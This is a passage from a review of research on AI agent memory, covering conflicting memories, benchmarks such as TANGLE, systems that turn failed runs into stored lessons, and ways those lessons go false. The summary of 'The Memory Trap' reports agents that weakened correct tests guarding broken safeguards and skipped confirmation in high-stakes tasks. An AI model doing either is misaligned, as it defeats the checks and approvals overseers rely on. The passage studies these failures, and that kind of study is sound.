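Kang and colleagues tested the router with GPT-4o and a Qwen model in 30 settings, some based on real historical changes to facts in Wikidata and Wikipedia. The router beat the better of the two fixed rules in every setting, by a median of 7.3 points on the tasks where the rules disagreed. Across all tasks, the gains were 2.0 to 2.3 points in the main experiment and 3.0 to 5.4 on the historical facts.

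Simpler methods did about as well as the router on average. One followed whichever rule had done better recently and was 71.7% accurate across the 30 settings, against 71.6% for the router, though the router had somewhat fewer harmful uses of stale records (707 against 746). Another used a local rule and consulted the global one only when a fact had no clear history. It scored 72.4%, but when groups of facts went stale together, it got only 66.3% of the disputed tasks right, while the router and the first method both got 94.2%. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using recent outcomes to decide how far distrust should spread than for this particular router.

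Slow feedback can reverse the benefit. With 16 facts and feedback arriving 96 tasks late, the router did 24.4 points worse than the better fixed rule on disputed tasks, because it withheld too many facts that had no history yet. A variant that used the global rule for those facts did 6.2 points better than the fixed rules.

### Conflicts with no single answer

RegimeCouncil depends on feedback that eventually shows whether a record was useful. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies questions an agent must answer even though its stored evidence supports more than one reply. The paper's benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases about 40 invented people. Each case pairs conflicting memories with an everyday request that leaves out the fact needed to choose between them.

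| Type of conflict | Cases | Example | Missing fact | Average score out of 20, from two graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on context | 193 | Greg, a firefighter, usually drinks on Fridays but declined before an early Saturday shift | Whether he works tomorrow | 14.8 and 15.0 |
| Behaviour that swings back and forth | 121 | Ethan has started logging every expense three times and stopped within about three weeks each time | What makes him stop | 10.8 and 10.1 |
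| Sources disagree | 227 | Two bank employees told Amina that she has a business account, but a printed summary calls it personal | The bank's current classification | 11.9 and 11.6 |

Several replies could be reasonable in each case, so there is no answer key. Graders give each response 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the information that would settle it, and staying faithful to the stored memories.

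The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, the model receives 8 to 11 curated memories about the case, mixed with six others on related topics. In the second, the same memories are scattered through months of invented conversation, about 48,000 tokens per person, and a memory system must extract them before the model answers. A failure on the first track comes from how the model handles the conflict, while a failure on the second can also come from information the memory system lost.

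Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the curated track. All five scored below 15 out of 20. The models were better at noticing conflicts, explaining them and staying faithful to the memories than at adjusting their confidence. Every model scored lowest on asking a useful question. The gap was widest for behaviour that swings back and forth. For example, a response can describe Ethan's three attempts accurately and still confidently recommend a fourth. In this category, faithfulness averaged about 3.5 points, confidence at most 1.03 and asking at most 0.69.

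In a subset of 60 cases, adding six related but irrelevant memories lowered the total score somewhat, by 0.6 points according to one grader and 0.9 according to the other. The models noticed the conflicts almost as often as before, and most of the loss came from what they did next.

On the second track, memory systems differed widely in how often they kept the whole conflict. Letta did so 91.7% of the time and Mem0 69.1%, while MemOS (46.2%) and A-mem (47.0%) lost at least part of it in more than half of the cases. When the whole conflict was kept, the models detected and explained it about equally well whichever system had stored it. Much of the difference between systems therefore arises before the model starts its answer. If a system keeps what the two bank employees told Amina but drops the printed summary, the model has no evidence against their account.

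Language models did the grading, which matters more here than in a test with an answer key. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 2,705 responses, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.84. They could still differ widely on a single response. For example, one gave some advice on piano practice 11 points and the other gave it 7. Two human annotators scored a separate set of 556 records. They gave the same score 59.1% of the time and came within one point 85.8% of the time, or 80.5% when sources disagreed. These figures measure agreement between the annotators, so they don't show that the models grade as people would. Small differences between models on TANGLE therefore mean little, but the gap of almost three points out of four between faithfulness and asking is hard to attribute to the grading.

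### Why fixed rules fail, and six possible actions

Yang and colleagues tried giving the agent a rule for each type of conflict to decide which memory to follow. For behaviour that swings back and forth, the rule was to follow the most recent memory. In Ethan's case, the agent would recommend detailed expense logging because he tried it last, even though his attempts have been getting shorter.

For conflicts that depend on context, they took a majority vote among the memories. The number of memories shows how often a situation came up but gives no information about whether Greg works tomorrow. The vote was also often close. It was tied in 28.0% of cases, and the margin was at most one memory in 71.5%, including ties.

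Disagreements between sources have been resolved with a fixed order of priority, but this can be unsafe. In one case, a clinic record says a child must not have ibuprofen, while her mother, Elena, says the paediatrician approved it and suspects that the clinic mixed in another child's record. Always favouring official records could enforce a filing error, and always favouring the parent could lead to a dangerous dose. The agent should have someone check with the paediatrician before it gives any instruction.

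Yang and colleagues' alternative, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy, has two stages. First, the model reads the memories and the request, notes what is uncertain and what information is missing, and chooses one of six actions:

- *Commit* to an answer.
- *Conditionalize*, by giving different advice for different circumstances.
- *Clarify*, by asking the user.
- *Verify* a claim with its source.
- *Defer* the decision.
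- Suggest a *reversible trial*.

The instructions call for the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, with more caution when a mistake would do more harm. The same model then writes a reply that carries out the chosen action. It is never told which type of conflict it faces. Greg might get advice that depends on tomorrow's shift, and Ethan might get a two-week trial of a simpler budget.

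Yang and colleagues tried the policy on three models, and it improved the match between confidence and evidence for all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 also covered more of the information the decision depended on and stayed as faithful to the memories as before. GPT-4o asked better questions and became more faithful, but still did worst on behaviour that swings back and forth. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the relevant information, which left its overall score almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 was the only grader for this comparison.

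The models' choices help to explain the difference, since offering cautious actions is useful only if the model selects them in the right cases. Sonnet chose a reversible trial in 68% of the cases about changing behaviour and verification in 74% of the cases where sources disagreed. Gemini committed to an answer in 37% and 40% of these cases, respectively.

### Does keeping contradictions make an agent hedge?

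An operator might object that an agent with many disputed claims in memory will never answer directly. TANGLE can't be used to test this objection, because all of its cases are meant to be unsettled. It would not penalize an agent that asks a question every time, even when the answer is already clear.

In *StateFuse*, Volkov, Li and Luo (2026) tested ways of handling contradictions on 282 questions from MemoryAgentBench, where the newest fact is usually right. Stores that kept both claims and stores that kept only the latest all scored 97.5% when the software had to choose an answer, so keeping the contradiction did not reduce accuracy. A cautious policy that declined to answer when the conflict was close lost about a third of the correct answers, lowering accuracy to 64.9%, but reduced wrong answers only from at most 2.5% to 2.1%.

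The same researchers got the opposite result in a simulated task where the agent could check a limited number of claims before acting. Agents with a cautious policy and a store that preserved the conflict succeeded every time after checking. When the store had already reduced the conflict to one value, the agent succeeded in 60% of tasks and acted confidently on a false claim in the other 40%. The task was artificial, but it shows that a preserved conflict can help an agent choose which claims to check.

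*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar trade-off with software that leaves some disputes open. Compared with always keeping the latest claim, the software reduced the rate of incorrect overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but it resolved fewer cases.

Whether to commit therefore depends on the price of a mistake as well as on the evidence. If *p* is the chance that the agent's preferred claim is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one and *c* the cost of asking, and if asking reliably settles the matter, then asking is worthwhile when

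c < (1 − p) × L

Suppose the agent is 95% sure of 1 May, a late audit file would cost the firm $10,000, and a phone call costs $20 of somebody's time. The expected loss from not asking is $500, so the agent should have someone call. If the same two dates concerned an office lunch that anyone could move, it should just pick one. The calculation depends on an accurate *p*, and an agent that says it is 95% sure when it is right 70% of the time will too often settle on a date without asking.

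A store can also make committing to a value less risky by making it reversible. The system in *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the agent one current value even during a dispute and flags it as contested. A later message can settle the dispute, and if somebody retracts a value, the software restores the one it replaced. In the paper's tests of retracted updates, the system recovered the earlier value every time, while a store that overwrote old values never did. Restoring the earlier value does not undo what the agent has already done based on the retracted one, so a clerk who was told 1 May would still need to be told about the correction.

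## Turning a failed run into a stored lesson

If an agent gives a clerk the wrong date because it relied on a careless email, it can correct the date in its memory store, but it also needs a lesson to keep it from relying on the next careless email. Turning a failed run into a useful lesson takes five steps: detecting the failure, finding its cause, putting the lesson into words, merging it with older lessons, and retrieving it when a similar task comes up.

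In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent writes lessons for another attempt at the same task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turns lessons into rules for new tasks. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of strategies that grows as tasks arrive. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, which keeps a long "playbook" and edits it one item at a time.

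### Detecting the failure

The export job has an easy failure signal, the automatic row check. Nobody has to ask the model for its opinion.

Reflexion detected failure differently depending on the task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a fixed rule ended a run if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 steps. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran its code against them. If a wrong program passed, the agent stopped trying and wrote no lesson. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, about 1% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion improved on GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, about 16% were wrong, and Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77% against 80%).

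A user can signal a failure by correcting the agent. ReasoningBank instead uses a language model, which reads the request and the record of what the agent did after each task, then labels the run a success or a failure without user feedback, a test or a correct answer. This works for almost any task, but a wrong label affects everything that follows. For example, if a failed run is labelled a success, ReasoningBank draws recommended strategies from it. ACE can learn from correct answers where they exist, or from the results of running the agent's code.

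### Finding the cause

In Reflexion, the model reads the trace of the failed attempt and suggests why it failed. One trace often fits several explanations. For instance, the failed export could be due to the missing time-zone conversion or to orders that a clerk entered by hand.

ExpeL lets the agent retry each training task, then prompts the model to compare a failed and a successful attempt at the same task and identify what made the difference. The comparison rules out causes present in both attempts, though two attempts usually differ in more than one way.

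ReasoningBank's basic version diagnoses a single run of each task, while an extended version runs each task five times and has the model compare the results. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the extended version raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, from 48.8% to 51.8%.

ACE splits the work into three roles. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector criticises the trace and can revise its criticism up to five times, and a Curator decides what to add to the playbook. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for all three, so the gains cannot come from a stronger model guiding a weaker one. They found that having a separate Reflector substantially improved the results.

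In all four systems, a language model diagnoses the failure by interpreting a trace, and the system can store that diagnosis without testing it.

### Wording the lesson

Reflexion prompts the model to write a few sentences giving a possible reason for the failure and a new plan. This note is about one task. ExpeL prompts the model for rules that would also help with other tasks.

ReasoningBank aims for more general lessons. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description, and a main text with the reasoning or advice. The model is supposed to leave out low-level details and keep what could transfer to other tasks. The items record strategies from successful runs and pitfalls from failed ones. For the export job, an item might be titled "Check time zones before filtering by date" and contain advice to compare the time zone of the request with that of the data.

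ACE's items are more specific and can include code or instructions for using a particular tool. An item for the export job might include the name of the column that holds order times, the fact that the times are in UTC, and the query that converts the date range. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods which favour short instructions tend to drop such details. They cite earlier work on writing software tests in which repeated optimisation kept producing near-identical advice that was too vague to be much use to a programmer, such as "create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

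The right amount of detail probably depends on the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that revises its own method of keeping notes, whereas ACE's method is fixed. The system's notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens across tasks, and it reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice runs.

A lesson such as "Update the test if it fails" can be good advice in its original setting but do harm if it omits that setting. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six frontier models in sessions with and without memory and found that notes from harmless work could lead to harmful actions in other tasks. In some sessions, agents had repaired tests that were out of date, and their notes later led agents to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. Similarly, after users asked agents to skip confirmation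 during minor coding chores, agents skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. The model wrote some of these notes too broadly and applied others too broadly when it read them.

### Merging and deleting

Reflexion keeps only the last few reflections, usually one to three, and drops older ones, so it has little to merge. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises Reflexion and similar methods for building context for a single interaction and accumulating no long-term knowledge.

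ExpeL keeps a numbered list of rules and lets the model add, edit, upvote or downvote them. A new rule starts with a score of 2. Each upvote or edit raises the score by 1, each downvote lowers it by 1, and the software deletes the rule at 0. Two downvotes are therefore enough to remove a new rule, with no upvotes or edits to offset them, while an older rule with many upvotes is hard to remove.

ReasoningBank simply adds new items to the store. Ouyang and colleagues chose this method to measure the value of the items separately from any benefit of more sophisticated maintenance. A product that used this method for months could accumulate duplicates and lessons that contradict each other.

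ACE gives every item an identifier and two counters, which track how many times the Generator marked the item as helpful and as harmful. Ordinary code adds the Curator's new items and updates the old ones in place. Another step compares items by meaning and removes duplicates, after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context window.

This design addresses what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step. After 60 steps on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving email, files and other everyday applications, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them in 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Editing single items makes such a collapse much less likely.

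ExpeL's votes and ACE's counters both record a model's opinion of whether a lesson helped, not a measured effect. An item marked helpful twelve times may have been present in twelve runs that would have succeeded without it.

### Retrieving the lesson

Reflexion puts its reflections into the prompt for the next attempt. ExpeL includes its whole list of rules, along with the most similar successful runs. ACE also provides its accumulated playbook, and the model picks out what is relevant. ReasoningBank searches for past tasks that resemble the new one and adds their memory items to the agent's instructions.

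An agent can fail to retrieve the right lesson even when it has stored it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from Continual-ARC, a test of whether agents improve as puzzles recur. One agent framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it selected six memory entries before it saw each task. In the 154 cases where a puzzle came back and a correct rule was available, the six entries included that rule only 40 times.

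All four systems improved on the same model working without lessons.

| System | Model | Test | Success without lessons | Success with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | GPT-4 | HumanEval | 80% | 91% |
| ExpeL | GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 writing the rules | ALFWorld | 40% | 59% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
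| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | up to 59.5% |

The rows are not a ranking, because Reflexion's agent retries the same problem while the other three systems have to apply old lessons to new tasks. Part of Reflexion's gain may therefore come from trying again. On agent tasks, ACE beat other ways of adapting the context by 10.6% on average, a smaller lead than it had over using no lessons. ExpeL, ReasoningBank and ACE also learn from successes, so their figures do not isolate the value of recording errors.

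### Testing a lesson before storing it

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments with more recent models. One uses Continual Learning Bench, in which an agent queries a database to answer a series of questions. After each answer, the agent learns the correct one and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, so only the notes carry over. In this setup, the agent can record a wrong answer, guess why it was wrong, check the guess against the database, and store the result as a rule.

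Successive Claude models completed more of this sequence, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections for the wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole sequence. Most of its entries contained a rule and how the model knew it was right, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls.

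박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a Korean summary, gives average scores for the newest models. Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.644 and 0.833. The older Opus 5 rose from 0.564 to about 0.82. The newer models gained less from memory because they scored higher without it and only slightly higher than Opus 5 with it.

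These gains were achieved under favourable conditions. The agent always found out the correct answer, which few workplaces provide, and its notes held past answers as well as lessons. Better models also wrote the better notes, so the comparison across generations can't show how much the style of the notes contributed.

Changing the instructions while keeping the model fixed gives clearer evidence. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without being told. When Anthropic instructed Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses explicitly, its score almost doubled. Lorica reports what appear to be the same results, 0.364 before and 0.641 after, without naming the model. Since the instruction asked for two things, some of the improvement may have come just from reading the notes.

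Anthropic also tested more specific note-taking rules, one at a time. Under the rule "record only failures", Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory. A likely reason is that the rule excludes confirmed facts and methods that worked, which made up much of what these models otherwise saved. An agent that reads only "the query without the conversion was wrong" still has to work out the right query. The result comes from one kind of task, but it is a good reason not to build a memory store that contains only errors.

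### Choosing what to record

A second set of Anthropic's experiments used the game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player explores a map, catches and trains creatures, and earns badges for beating eight opponents. The agent had a folder for notes and no rules about what to put in it. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had earned one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders. It had saved a file for each battle, item and character. Fable 5 had earned four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus a main file of goals and plans.

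Sonnet 3.7's records went out of date as the game moved on, and maintaining them took more and more of its time. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 saved routes, plans and rules, and left out anything the screen would show anyway, such as its money or position. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

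*i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, by qingze, describes an earlier comparison by Anthropic that followed the same pattern. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files, including one of lessons from its own failures. In both comparisons, the stronger model would probably have gone further whatever it wrote down, so the badges are weak evidence for short notes. The 17 steps without a move are better evidence that a large store can hinder an agent.

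A stored lesson can easily look sensible but rest on little evidence, as one of Fable 5's does. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, the model wrote that after three failures it should change the timing of its button presses, and that this had worked immediately. The entry includes a condition, an action and a result. But catching in the game depends partly on luck, so the eighth attempt might have succeeded with the old timing.

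### Revising notes between sessions

An agent writes its notes in the middle of a job, before it knows what will matter, so several systems revisit the notes later. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) proposed using idle time for this kind of work. A model processes the available material before anyone asks about it and saves its conclusions. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model then needed about a fifth as much computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. The tests did not measure whether a model can find errors in its own notes.

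In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced *dreaming*, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and edits the notes. During dreaming, the model can compare the notes with the original traces.

In one *Pokémon* run, this comparison corrected a false note. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with a western entrance and an eastern exit. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude wrongly noted that a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, was on the eastern side. When it left the building, it therefore recorded Mt. Moon as done, walked away from the cave and fell off the ledge. It blamed the fall on going too far west, which left the false note intact.

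Anthropic then continued the game twice. With the original notes, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times, wrote that it would stop rather than keep going in circles, and never reached the next city. Before the other continuation, a dreaming model compared the notes with the trace, found the error and rewrote the entry. Claude then walked straight back to Mt. Moon and later reached the city.

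This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often dreaming catches errors. It was also a favourable one, because the trace contained enough information to refute the note. For the failed export, a dreaming model could confirm from the trace that the query had no time-zone conversion, but the trace would not show that a clerk had entered some orders by hand.

Dreaming can also reorganise what an agent has learned. Anthropic had Opus 5 build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 files belonging to a software company it had acquired, and tested it with 25 questions. Answers based on the wiki alone met 13% of the grading criteria after 2 sessions of work on it and 48% after 128. Answers from searching the files directly met 53%, and answers using both met 61%. On 24 questions about company mergers, many of which needed facts from several documents, the wiki scored 87% and search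 73%. The wiki gave no clear benefit on another task whose answers could usually be found in a single document. In a further case, Claude produced a wiki larger than its sources, turning ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 203 kilobytes of pages.

In one of these wikis, several agents wrote to a shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries, so a legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts that graders looked for. Anthropic had Claude reflect on the failure, propose new instructions and rebuild the wiki. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word. According to Lorica, the second version captured all 57 facts. The rerun tested the diagnosis, but on the same contracts as the failed run.

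Dreaming can also move a note into the short text that the harness loads at the start of every session. The agent then has the note without searching for it, but a false note placed there will reach every later session too.

### What an error entry should contain

These results suggest what to write down after a failure. The entry below is for the export job.

| Field | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
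| Task | Nightly export of New York orders for 3 March, live database | Sensible design |
| Expected result | 4,380 orders, from the accounting system | Sensible design |
| Observed result | 4,112 orders; row check failed | Sensible design |
| Evidence | Links to the query and the check's output in the trace | One direct example, the Mt. Moon note |
| Suspected cause | The query applied a New York date to times in UTC | Indirect: systems that store diagnoses improved overall |
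| Confidence in the cause | Untested | Some support for testing guesses, none for a numerical score |
| Scope | Queries that filter this database by order time | Experiments show the harm of losing it |
| Retire when | The database's time setting changes, or the converted query fails | Experiments support retiring entries on the basis of results |

The first three fields keep the failure separate from its explanation. If the diagnosis is wrong, a reader can still see that 268 orders were missing and look for another cause. None of the experiments above compared entries with and without these fields, so the case for them rests on common sense.

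The evidence field should point to specific tool results, though a product may record less. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that identifies the agent and session a memory came from, but not which observation supports it. QCon San Francisco's *Dreams on Paper* (2026), the abstract of a talk by the software developer Brian Douglas, proposes a stricter standard, in which every observation has a "receipt" that names the session, turn and outcome behind it.

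A label such as "untested", "confirmed by rerun" or "refuted" is easier to defend as a record of confidence than a figure such as 80%. The figure means little until someone has compared many such figures with results. Opus 4.7 and later models used labels like these in their notes, and the instruction that raised Sonnet 4.6's score included telling it to test its guesses.

Lampinen's experiments show why an entry needs a scope, but they did not test whether writing the scope down prevents the problem. The best evidence for retiring entries comes from TEPA, which did far worse without its retirement step when the right tool changed without notice. However, that step responds to repeated failures, whereas somebody has to foresee and check the condition in the table.

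Douglas also proposes replaying an old session with the lesson applied, and trusting the lesson more if the result holds across different models and harnesses. The agent can run a simple version of this test by repeating the 3 March export with the converted date range and no other change. If the new file contains 4,380 orders, the suspected cause is confirmed. If it contains 4,371, the conversion accounts for most of the gap, and the entry should stay open until somebody finds the other nine orders.

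## How stored lessons come to be false

*Always-On Agents* notes that reflective agents store their lessons without a separate check, such as rerunning the failed task, that they are true. A *confabulated lesson* is a confident but false diagnosis of a failure, which the agent stores and later acts on. The term comes from psychology, where confabulation means mistaking something made up for something observed.

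Recent experiments show four ways in which stored lessons can mislead an agent. The agent may misread why a run failed, or blame a specific cause for a failure that was only bad luck. A lesson may be right when the agent writes it but go out of date later. And an agent that grades or rereads its own work can repeat a mistake until it appears in most of the stored lessons.

### Misreading a failure

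In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for false diagnoses in the published logs of Reflexion, whose agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt. The logs cover 134 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, with up to 15 attempts per task. The simulator restates the task at the start of every attempt, so the agent always has the correct instructions.

To find agents that were stuck on one diagnosis, Dixit and colleagues defined the *Reflection Repetition Rate*:

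RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly repeat an earlier one) / (number of reflections − 1)

Two reflections count as near-repeats if a standard text comparison scores their similarity at 0.85 or more out of 1. Suppose the export agent fails five nights in a row and writes a reflection after each failure. It blames time zones in the first, the file format in the second, and the upload in the fifth. The third and fourth repeat the second almost word for word. Two of the four reflections after the first are therefore near-repeats, a rate of 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory *frozen* at 0.5 or above. The rate can be computed from the logs alone, but it detects repetition rather than error. A memory that kept repeating a correct diagnosis would also count as frozen.

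The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the tasks, and its memory froze in 16 of them. None of the 121 reflections from those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Leaving out the object's name is only a rough sign of a false diagnosis, since a reflection could be right without naming the object, or name it and still be wrong.

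To find out whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved only two tasks within ten attempts. It solved both on the first attempt, though it had needed seven and eight attempts with its reflections. The researchers conclude that the other 14 tasks were too hard for the model regardless of what was in its memory, but their figures leave some doubt about this. They report that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks with its original reflections, yet they also list how many attempts each task took to solve, from 2 to 14. If the list is right, the agent eventually solved all 14 of the harder tasks with the reflections that were suspected of misleading it.

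The problem probably arises because ALFWorld reports only whether the agent succeeded, so the model has to guess which step went wrong. To address this, the researchers wrote a program that searches the trace for repeated actions and actions that got the reply "Nothing happens". The program adds these to the prompt for the next reflection, along with the task. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. Restating the task in the prompt may explain much of the improvement in naming the right object.

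They tried the same idea on four programming problems with frozen memories, this time quoting the failed test. The agent solved two of the four before the change and two after it, gaining one and losing another.

The original logs came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4o-mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the model solved only 2 of the 16 tasks and its average repetition rate was still 0.53. It also made a new kind of mistake. It wrote its reflections as numbered advice, and in one task it sent such advice to the simulator as a command for nine attempts. Using a better model therefore removed the most obvious false diagnoses but not the repetition. Both models are far behind current ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would get stuck.

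Zhu, Qi and colleagues (*Beyond Self-Reflection*, 2026) give a more recent estimate, based on human judgements of lessons from simulated customer service for a shop. They counted a lesson as a *self-confirmation trap* only if the agent had made an error and the lesson endorsed it. In their example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

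On tasks with at least one failed run, 22% of the lessons that agents wrote from a single run of their own were traps. The figure was 16% for ReasoningBank and 11% for the version of ReasoningBank that compares several runs of the same task. At these rates, a store with hundreds of lessons would contain dozens of traps.

### Learning from bad luck

Sometimes an agent fails without having made a mistake. Suppose one export tool works on nine nights out of ten and another works on six. An agent that picks the first tool has chosen well, even on a night when the tool fails. Psychologists call judging a decision by its result, instead of by what was known at the time, *outcome bias*. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this bias in people in 1988.

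In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether written lessons carry this bias from one run to the next. The study uses 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that do the same job at the same cost. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeds 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent uses one of the tools, and the experimenter decides whether the call succeeds or fails with a temporary error. A model writes a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then reads the log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item, and names the tool it would call first next time.

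The reader gets one of eight possible memory items, or arms. Six are lessons, two written under each of three sets of instructions. In each pair, one lesson comes from the run the reader was told about, and the other comes from a copy of that run with the opposite outcome. The first set of instructions comes from ReasoningBank, which has one prompt for successful runs and another for failed ones. The seventh item is a true but irrelevant fact, and the eighth is a bare order to use the worse tool.

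The main measure is an *interaction*, which shows how much more the earlier result sways a reader who has the lesson than one who has the irrelevant fact. If W is the share of readers who choose the worse tool, the interaction is

(W after failure − W after success, with the lesson) − (W after failure − W after success, with the irrelevant fact)

When the earlier run had used the better tool and failed by chance, readers given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for readers given an irrelevant fact and 0.4% for those given a lesson from a successful run. All of them had the same log, and the lesson contained no observation about the tools that was missing from it. The lesson's effect was (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, where the second bracket removes the effect of simply hearing that the tool had failed.

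Lucky successes by the worse tool had almost no effect on readers' choices. Readers chose that tool in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given the irrelevant fact.

Some of the switching after a failure is defensible. The interaction was only 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures are independent one-off events, but 18.1 points in the half without that statement. Without it, a reader might reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, so only the smaller figure clearly measures error.

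A new session can also misapply sound advice. One lesson by Qwen 3.8 Max recommends trying the other tool *in the same run* if a backup tool fails. The new session took this as a reason to start the next run with the worse tool. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

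| Model | Lesson, ReasoningBank's instructions | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, with a note on judging decisions | Lesson, one instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
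| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The last two columns show results for reworded instructions. The first rewording adds three sentences that tell the model to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second uses the same prompt after successes and failures, and invites the model to say so if nothing needs to change. Nakayashiki suggests, but has not tested, that ReasoningBank's failure prompt causes part of the problem. That prompt tells the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent the failure, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. The second rewording helped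 more on average, but neither did much for Mistral Large 4.

In the study, one session reads one lesson once and names a tool without running it, which is only one step of a longer process. Nakayashiki also notes that no reader saw the failure restated as a plain fact without advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice. Each model read its own lessons, so a high rate could mean that it writes bad lessons or reads them badly. Finally, every failure in the study was meaningless. An instruction that makes a model slow to blame a tool might also stop it from noticing when a tool has really broken.

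### When the tool changes

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied tools that change. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, a calendar field is named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In the task list, the highest priority is 1 in one version and 4 in the other.

An agent first completes a task on one version of the services. It then gets a similar task, either on the same version, where its experience is valid, or on the other version, where its experience is outdated. Another agent gets the second task with no experience. The services accept outdated requests without an error. For example, if the agent lists the participants under "attendees" when the calendar uses "guests", the calendar ignores the field and stores an event with no participants.

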